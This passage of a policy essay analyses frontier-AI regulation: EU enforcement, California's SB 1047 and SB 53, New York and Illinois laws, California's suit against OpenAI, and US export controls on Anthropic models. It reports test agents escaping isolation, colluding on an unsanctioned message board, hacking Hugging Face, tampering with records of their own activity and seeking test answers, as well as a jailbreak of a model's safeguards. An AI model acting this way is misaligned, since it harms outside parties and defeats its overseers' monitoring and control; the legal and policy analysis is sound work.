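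Lobbying surely mattered as well. In July 2025 more than 40 European chief executives, including those of Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on the duties for both models and high-risk uses. Only the duties for high-risk uses were paused, so lobbying alone does not explain the outcome. Timing probably also played a part, because it is easier to postpone duties that nobody has started to follow. The duties on models had already taken effect when the Commission made its proposal, and most leading developers had signed the Code.

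### Enforcement so far

On August 24, 2026, the AI Office sent model developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that on September 11, after several incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. The spokesman also said that the Act was "fully enforced", although the duties on hiring and credit were not.

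The Commission may struggle to carry out such threats. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Brando Benifei, who helped lead the Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of one OpenAI incident from a company blog post. By October the Commission faced wider criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

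The omnibus also made the AI Office the supervisor of most systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise both the tool and the model. It could then trace a bias in the tool back to the model, which a national regulator would find difficult. This change brings the regulation of models and uses closer together, whereas Maldonado argues that laws on frontier models and laws on uses should stay separate and refer to each other where needed.

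But the same office would also have to deal with any emergency involving a frontier model. If French officials suspected that OpenAI's tool unfairly rejected older applicants, they would have to ask the AI Office to act, and the office could take up to four months just to tell them whether it would.

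## State laws on frontier developers, from SB 1047 to SB 53

The EU's AI Act imposes few duties on developers until a model reaches the market. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have imposed duties before training began and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that mainly require frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

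### What SB 1047 required

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, at a cost of more than $100 million. The bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), aimed to prevent "critical harms", including mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It excluded harms where the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

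SB 1047 would have required a developer to protect a covered model against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down, all before training it. A full shutdown would have meant stopping training and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The developer would also have had to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, such as a power company that relied on the model. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained that operators of large computing clusters would have had to know who their customers were and be able to cut off a training run.

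After training, the developer had to test whether the model could cause a critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent it. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model and could use it in-house only for training, evaluation or legal compliance. An independent auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

Ball and Ramakrishnan note that the attorney general could have sought damages from a developer whose lack of reasonable care led to a critical harm. For violations that hurt people, damaged property or imminently threatened public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model that cost $300 million to train, the maximum would have been $30 million for a first violation and $90 million for a later one. The attorney general could also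 have asked a court to stop a violation before anyone got hurt.

### Supporters and opponents

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support (Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024)). Wiener argued that it required only the safety testing that the big developers had already promised. CBS News reported that supporters also hoped other states would follow.

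Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote to lawmakers that SB 1047 would "jeopardize open-source models" and "rely on standards that do not exist", according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Some of the wider dispute may have come from misrepresentations of the bill's text, as Brookings pointed out while the bill awaited Newsom's decision. For example, the bill would not have required developers to shut down copies of their models that other people had downloaded.

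Sherman's objection still had substance. The bill would have required a developer's tests to account for other people modifying the model, including by removing its safeguards. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot repair a weak safeguard the next day, as a company that runs the model on its own servers can, so it would have had more trouble showing that the remaining risk was reasonable. Supporters of containment would consider that a strength of the bill.

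Sherman was also right about standards. In 2024 experts had not agreed on a test for how much a model raises the chance of a biological attack, so a developer might not have learned what "unreasonable risk" meant until a court ruled against it.

### Newsom's veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill ignored "whether an AI system is deployed in high-risk environments" and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This argument for regulating uses makes sense for harms that depend on the setting, because software that ranks job applicants needs different rules from software that suggests recipes.

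Regulating AI by its uses makes much less sense for the harms in SB 1047. Someone who wants help attacking a water system will probably ask a general-purpose chatbot, perhaps the same one that suggests recipes, and few regulators would classify suggesting recipes as a high-risk use. The danger comes from what the model can do for anyone with access to it. The bill's duties would also have applied to each model as a whole, so a developer would not have needed a separate safety assessment for recipes.

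Newsom also argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill would then give the public "a false sense of security". He had better evidence for this, since OpenAI had released the small but capable o1-mini that same month. But this argument supports covering more models, or choosing them by what they can do. It is hard to reconcile with his complaint that the bill covered too much, and a law on high-risk settings would not solve the problem of dangerous small models either.

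Newsom still favored early action. He wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days. He also mentioned that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Earlier that month he had warned that the bill could have "a chilling effect on the industry", according to CBS News. I suspect this worry mattered more than his argument about the settings in which AI is used, and the law he signed a year later supports that reading.

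### The California report

Newsom asked three academics and policy experts for advice on a replacement. One was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047 and whose AI startup had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024). Newsom wanted a future bill to cover only AI that companies deploy in high-risk settings and use for critical decisions or with sensitive data, but the group concentrated on frontier models.

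*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025) recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices and testing, and that the law protect whistleblowers and outside researchers who evaluate models. It also recommended a system for reporting harm after release. None of its eight principles calls for banning dangerous releases or requiring developers to be able to shut a model down, and the report took no position on any particular bill.

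In the report, Bommasani and colleagues reject the idea that lawmakers should wait for proof of harm. They count simulations, historical cases and adversarial testing as evidence, as well as injuries that have already happened. They support disclosure partly because it would produce better evidence for later laws.

They also considered how a law should decide whom to cover, whether by compute, cost, capability or impact. They call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommend choosing one that suits the law's purpose, with a way to replace it as technology changes. Each type has a different weakness:

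| Threshold | Example | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | More than 10^26 FLOP in training | The developer can estimate it before training | Misses small models with dangerous skills |
| Cost | More than $100 million in training | Spares developers with little money | The same training run gets cheaper over time |
| Capability | A model can carry out a cyberattack unaided | Closest to the actual danger | Known only after training, and only if the tests are good |
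| Impact | More than 10 million users | Reflects how many people a fault could affect | A dangerous model may have few users |

SB 1047 covered a model only if it exceeded both the compute and the cost thresholds. If a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP cost $120 million and prices then halved, a second company could train an equally capable model for $60 million, and the bill would not cover it. A threshold based on compute alone would instead cover more and more models over time. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to pass 10^26 FLOP, in February 2025, and the research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Maldonado.

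### SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It took effect on January 1, 2026. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called it "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch".

SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP, wherever people use it. It would cover even a model that only suggests recipes, and Newsom had criticized SB 1047 for the same feature. He could reply that he had objected to *stringent* standards for basic functions, and that requiring developers to publish a document is not stringent. But the use-based argument helped justify the veto of a binding law and had little influence on its replacement, in which the legislature removed most of the binding duties but still based coverage on the model rather than its use.

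The strictest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework describes how the company identifies and responds to dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased weights and manages risks from using its models internally. The company chooses the danger levels and the safeguards.

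When a large developer releases a model, it must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. It normally sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use every three months. Smaller frontier developers need only publish basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, but must also report critical safety incidents. The act's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that hides an incident would not face them.

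SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But the law defines incidents narrowly. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, though a warning would be most useful before anyone gets hurt. A federal bill from the Office of Representative Trahan defines any unauthorized access to the weights as a critical incident. SB 53 does cover one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring and this materially increases catastrophic risk, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

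The act forbids frontier developers to retaliate against employees who report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities. It protects only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers the same danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and tell the employee who made a report each month what the company has done about it.

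Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. The bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier draft would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it would have barred developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" (Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025)). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but only after legislators agreed to amend it. She had objected that the original bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

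Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. They removed the ban and replaced most of the act with California's wording. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*). Vagueness was a fair complaint about the ban, but it does not explain the lower penalties. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

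The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is stricter than California's law in a few ways. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement. The statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and the act does not tell the office to judge whether the model is safe, so filing is not the same as getting a safety license. The act has no whistleblower section.

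Illinois went further with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, and most of it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The act combines New York's 72-hour deadline, filing requirement and penalties with whistleblower protection like California's. From January 1, 2028, it also requires large developers to publish a framework and pay for an independent audit every year.

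The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the fee must not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably needed, but it can require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions to protect such things as trade secrets and security.

*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, welcomes the audits. It reports that New York dropped a similar requirement after negotiations "featuring heavy industry influence", and that much of the tech lobby fought the Illinois bill, though Anthropic and OpenAI did not. The audits should reveal if a company quietly skips tests it promised, but they may not reveal that it promised too little, because the auditor checks compliance with the law and the company's framework, neither of which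 has to set a maximum acceptable risk.

### One developer under the three laws

Suppose that in 2028 a company with $2 billion in annual revenue spends $300 million training a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Its tests show that the model can break into a power company's control systems without help. The company adds a filter that blocks most such requests, but its own safety staff can get around it in an afternoon. The table shows what would happen under each law if the company operates in all three states.

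| Event | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company trains the model | Allowed | Allowed after filing a disclosure statement | Allowed after filing a disclosure statement |
| It releases the model in breach of its own framework | Penalty of up to $1 million | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation | Same as New York, and the audit may expose the breach |
| It weakens the framework first, then releases the model | Allowed if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days | Same | Same |
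| A thief copies the weights, and nobody gets hurt | No report required | No report required | No report required |
| The model, acting alone, causes a blackout that kills 60 people | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
| The company fires a safety employee for warning the state | Forbidden | Not covered by the act | Forbidden |

None of the three laws forbids the release simply because the model is dangerous. A $1 million penalty is less than five hours' revenue for this company, so the fine would hardly deter it. It would have more to fear from bad publicity and from the victims' families, who could use the broken promise as evidence of negligence. The company would also struggle to weaken its framework quietly, because it must publish an honest justification.

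SB 1047 would have barred the company from releasing the model if the remaining risk was unreasonable, and California could have asked a court to block the release. But officials would have had to learn about the weak filter in time and persuade a judge. A company determined to release the model would have argued that its filter was good enough.

The three laws also define catastrophic cyberattacks more narrowly than SB 1047 did. They cover attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, while SB 1047 also covered attacks for which a model gave a person precise instructions. Even though 60 people died in the attack on the power company, the developer might not have to report it under any of the three laws if a human hacker had directed each step.

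### Compliance and objections

SB 53 is the only one of the three laws whose main duties are already in force. The legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, so a published framework is weak evidence that the law has changed anything. However, a company can now be penalized for breaking its own promises.

The first public dispute over such a promise came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods. The dispute illustrates a weakness of the law, since a company can write its own standard and then argue for the most lenient reading of it.

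Outsiders cannot easily check incident reports or developers' summaries of risk from internal use of their models, because California exempts both from its public records law. From January 1, 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of incidents that does not name the companies. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

Supporters of containment can fairly object that these laws would not stop a reckless developer. The California legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that safety would still depend partly on developers taking due care, and that smaller companies might one day need rules too. Disclosure can help in the meantime if officials act on what they learn, but under these laws, reporting a dangerous model does not trigger any power to restrict it.

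Maldonado objects from the other side that the 10^26 threshold has no strong technical basis and will impose a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. This objection will get stronger as more models cross the threshold. For now, the revenue threshold spares small companies most of the work, and California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year. The cost of complying with all three states' laws should also be modest, because the laws share most definitions and one framework could largely satisfy them all. The Illinois audits are the main additional expense.

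## The Hugging Face break-in and California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers. The agents ran on experimental versions of OpenAI's models. Use-based rules usually begin with a deployer, but here the only user was the developer.

### The attack in July

Hugging Face runs an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills and had tried to isolate them from the internet, but they got past its controls and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI announced an "unprecedented cyber incident" on July 21.

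OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate on its premises for a total of six days. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings on August 26 in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They posted some 70,000 messages and files, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test, while Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to get the answers.

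OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The investigators can't fully explain how OpenAI missed it, because OpenAI asked them to look only at events between July 7 and July 13, according to Fortune (2026). California's case depends partly on what happened before July 7.

The known damage was modest. The agents accessed five customer datasets on Hugging Face, and the company found no effect on its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data, presumably meaning its own customers' data.

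### Break-ins by other models

Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-ins within days of OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases that the company disclosed between July 30 and September 9. In these cases, Claude models entered real outside systems during hacking tests, and one model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where strangers could have downloaded it.

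In August 2026, CNN reported that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). In September 2026, The Indian Express reported that Google's model had entered three companies' systems (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

In an earlier case, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". If the agent had taken patients' records, officials could not have warned anyone for three months.

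Some incidents did not involve a break-in. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits list a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police.

### California's complaint

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company the foundation controls. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general laws, neither written for AI.

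The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, while it broke its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. He only has to show that the public was likely to be deceived, so he avoids much of the difficulty of proving causation, as do the attorneys general suing over ChatGPT.

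The second is the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. A typical case involves a factory that pollutes a river, but California courts have applied the law more broadly. In 2017 an appeals court held three companies responsible for dealing with lead paint in older homes, because they had promoted the paint while knowing its dangers. Bonta argues that OpenAI's tests put at risk almost any product or service that relies on a computer system or an internet connection.

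The nuisance claim is probably the harder one to win. A nuisance normally has to affect a substantial number of people, and the agents attacked one platform and reached five datasets. Courts can stop a threatened nuisance, but they usually require more than a possibility of harm.

Bonta's best evidence of a continuing threat is OpenAI's admission to his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua. But the total doesn't show how many affected anyone outside the company. Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide those details and of answering his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

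### What the state wants

Bonta asks the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged violations and remove the danger. He also wants restitution, any profits from the violations, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The size of the penalty depends on what the court counts. If it counted each loss of control once against each defendant, the total would be about:

**80 incidents × 2 defendants × $2,500 = $400,000**

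That amount would hardly affect OpenAI. If the court instead counted each view of a misleading safety promise, a million views would bring the total to $5 billion. California courts have counted individual marketing messages in other cases, so OpenAI may have more to fear from the claim about its promises than from the break-in.

The order could matter more than the money. A judge could require OpenAI to isolate its tests properly or let an outside expert inspect them. Either requirement would be containment under a law that does not mention AI. But the order would bind only OpenAI, and the judge would have to write technical rules with the help of opposing lawyers.

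OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge, and that OpenAI has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google support his first point, but they wouldn't excuse carelessness by OpenAI.

The nonprofits' suit, dated four days before Bonta's, names all four companies and SpaceX's AI business. It relies on the same Unfair Competition Law, but private plaintiffs must show they lost money or property, and an attorney general does not. An organization can sometimes meet that requirement by showing that it spent money countering the practice. If the nonprofits can't, only a public prosecutor could sue the other companies under this law.

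### Whether OpenAI should have seen it coming

Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. He alleges that OpenAI knew its models behaved unpredictably and could find new security flaws, and that it tested them in a flawed environment after removing safeguards it builds into its public models. He also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped.

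The allegation about removing safeguards is the weakest. A developer has to test a model without safeguards to learn what a thief could do with it, and supporters of containment want developers to run such tests. But the isolated environment is then the main protection left, so the developer has a strong reason to watch it closely.

The earlier warning signs are better evidence. An employee who saw agents misusing other people's systems and let the tests continue would have been reckless, while one who overlooked a line in an enormous log might have been careless at most. The June breach in Australia would help Bonta if he can show that OpenAI knew about it before July.

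OpenAI's statements are hard to reconcile. The word "unprecedented" suggests that nobody could have expected the attack, while Pusateri's reply suggests that the problem was familiar. The Decoder reported that by late July METR had documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving at the major AI companies. Those incidents make some kind of escape look foreseeable, though not necessarily a coordinated attack by 700 agents. California probably needs to prove only that OpenAI should have expected the general danger.

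### Where SB 53 fits

SB 53 could still matter in the suit, although it is not one of the two laws cited on the complaint's first page. A prosecutor can use a breach of another statute to show that a business practice was "unlawful".

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for the duty to report incidents, according to Mission Local. A loss of control must be reported only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Other harm must be reported if it results from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The access to five datasets in this attack falls far short of that level of harm.

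SB 53's provision on models that deceive their developers is a closer fit. Sixteen days after Snow spoke, the METR investigators reported that agents had found ways to tamper with records of their own activity, so the argument for applying the provision was stronger by the end of August. But lawyers could argue at length about whether the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

Bonta might have more success arguing that OpenAI breached its duty to follow its published safety framework. He alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, and if its public framework contained the same promises, the company may also have violated SB 53. The law sets a low standard, though. During an earlier dispute, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project described it to Fortune (2026) as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

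On August 21 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation, which Constantin describes as the first such request from a major AI lab. The proposal would require developers to watch for conduct that could both bypass an outsider's security and expose confidential information. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not the false report to the Philadelphia police, which exposed no confidential information. The request is a notable concession, since OpenAI had opposed SB 53. It may also benefit the company, which has already paid for stronger safeguards that smaller rivals would find expensive.

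### Which rules could have governed the test

Officials in 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office wrote in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model, but OpenAI was testing the model in-house. The difference matters because most AI laws start to apply at release or later. Colorado's new law, for example, would not apply because the agents made no decision about anyone's job, loan or home.

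Supporters of use-based regulation could answer that testing is also a use. California already regulates it as one by requiring permits to test driverless cars. In November 2026, after videos of traffic violations spread online, the state's motor vehicle department ordered the taxi company Waymo to leave the freeways immediately. Lansing (2026), in *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability*, contrasts this order with the suit against OpenAI. The department could act at once because it controls the permits, while Bonta sued four months after the attack and still has to persuade a judge.

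A similar permit for hacking tests could require the developer to isolate the agents, monitor them with software the agents cannot alter, and stop the test if one escapes. The permit would depend on how the developer used the AI, but it would work as containment. It would also cover small models with dangerous skills. But it might burden university researchers who test much weaker agents, so a legislature would need to exempt them.

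According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), Scott Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047. He is only partly right that the bill would have helped. Besides the safety protocol and the shutdown switch, it would have required developers to report within 72 hours any incident in which a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

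But the bill still allowed in-house evaluation, so it would not have banned the July test. A shutdown switch or a reporting deadline also does little good until a company knows its agents are attacking someone. The most useful rule in July would have required OpenAI to monitor the test as it ran.

OpenAI has since adopted some of these measures itself. In a policy statement, it describes stronger isolation, wider monitoring, and a safety evaluation required before its Astra model could be used more broadly inside the company. It also paused some internal work on Astra until it had better security controls, according to Fortune (2026). Such rules are therefore practical, at least for a rich company.

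METR wants companies to log such incidents and submit the worst to independent investigation, much as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes. The board reconstructed the last six seconds before the Tempe collision from records it could demand, while METR's investigators had to rely on what OpenAI let them see.

### The case for relying on ordinary law

People who oppose a special regime for AI can point out that hacking was already illegal. Federal law forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorization, whatever tool is used. Negligence law applies even to a company that never sold a product. Bonta did not need a new statute to sue, and the one California law written for frontier developers did not require OpenAI to report the attack. If legislators cannot predict how AI will fail, broad existing laws may work better than a narrow statute written for AI.

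This argument is persuasive about whether the law can hold a developer responsible, but less so about computer crime, because prosecutors usually have to prove that a person intended the break-in. OpenAI says nobody there knew about it, and an AI agent cannot be a criminal defendant. The case would be much simpler if an employee had ordered the same attack.

Negligence does not require intent, so it fits the facts better. Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI supervised its agents too loosely. However, Hugging Face's losses may be mainly staff time and repair costs, and California courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses caused by carelessness. A victim also has to know about a break-in before it can sue, and Australia did not know for three months.

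All of these laws were in force before July, and agents from four companies still broke into outside systems. The threat of a lawsuit did not make OpenAI monitor its agents well enough to notice an attack that lasted more than two days. Liability may still have prevented other break-ins, but nobody can count those. The same agents might have done far more harm in a hospital's network, and liability deters a company less when the harm could exceed what it can pay.

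The claim that OpenAI misled the public also depends on OpenAI having made promises. A developer that had never described its test environment would be much harder to accuse of deception, so relying only on deception claims would give companies a reason to reveal less. SB 53 partly solves this problem by requiring safety frameworks, which a prosecutor can compare with what the developers did.

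## Government controls on releasing and training advanced models

California sued OpenAI four months after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. The federal government had acted much faster against Anthropic in June 2026, when a letter from the Commerce Department led the company to withdraw two models worldwide within hours. Some containment proposals would go further by limiting what companies may train.

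### The June 2026 order and the withdrawal of two models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, about two months after Anthropic announced how good its Mythos model was at hacking. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the order told agencies to develop a classified test of hacking ability and decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the government would help select. The order says it does not impose mandatory licensing, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes it as an expansion of voluntary oversight.

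On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against hacking and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both versions to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

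The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, said the method could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a milder account, in which the method led Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. It adds that every other model Anthropic tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

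Anthropic was defending its own product, but if its tests were sound, the order did little to keep this particular ability from foreign hackers. Officials may have worried more about what the next method would unlock. That would be reasonable, since Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to such methods.

Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon method in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable returned the next day. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research.

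OpenAI changed its plans too. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told officials who they were. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not want this process to become the long-term default. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

### Licensing in practice

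Conner (2026) calls this a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare, and makes the full argument in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. No single step created a license, but after Anthropic lost access to its own market, other developers had good reason to treat government requests as orders. The Foundation for American Innovation, on the other side of American politics, reached the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

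GPT-5.6 fits this description well, because OpenAI postponed a planned open launch and then waited for approval. Under a formal license, though, a company would at least know what it must do and what happens if it refuses. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of licensing, because the government acted after the release and without clear criteria.

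The legal basis is also uncertain. Under the export regulations, the Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which requires it to get a license immediately, without the usual public rulemaking. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export.

Letting a foreigner chat with a model is much less clearly an export. The model's weights would probably qualify as technology, but a Fable user never sees them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a prompt and its answer as a release of the model's technology. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can collect millions of answers and train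 a copy on them. But the regulations do not treat sharing a finished program with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the program's source code.

Rozenshtein finds the legal theory plausible but thinks it has gaps. The government might have a better case for controlling particular answers, such as instructions for building a cyberweapon, than for controlling all access. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23. The government lifted the controls a week later, which makes a ruling on the question less likely.

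The voluntary framework has a different legal problem. Just Security points out that the June order cites no statute that would let the administration require developers to get permission before releasing a model. If a developer refused to take part, the government would have to find that power elsewhere, as it tried to do with export law.

### A framework that nobody outside can read

The administration finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner lists basic facts that remain unknown, including which models it covers and whether a developer can also share a model with foreign governments. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that big companies have read the framework, while the administration largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Startups that have not seen the framework cannot prepare for the review.

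*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the framework as covering certain models whose developers do not release their code. If that is right, the review may leave out models whose code is released, which nobody can withdraw afterward.

Allen's organization, the nonprofit Protect Democracy, sued on September 1 to learn the framework's contents, participants and legal basis. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the government later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Officials have a good reason to keep the hacking test secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass it, but that reason does not apply to the companies' names or the framework's legal basis.

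Secrecy matters more here because the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had insisted on limits to the military use of its models. The Pentagon had tried to designate the company a "supply chain risk". Transformer suspects that the June order was partly retaliation. The motive is hard to judge because the Amazon report gave officials a genuine reason to act, but published criteria would have made judging it much easier.

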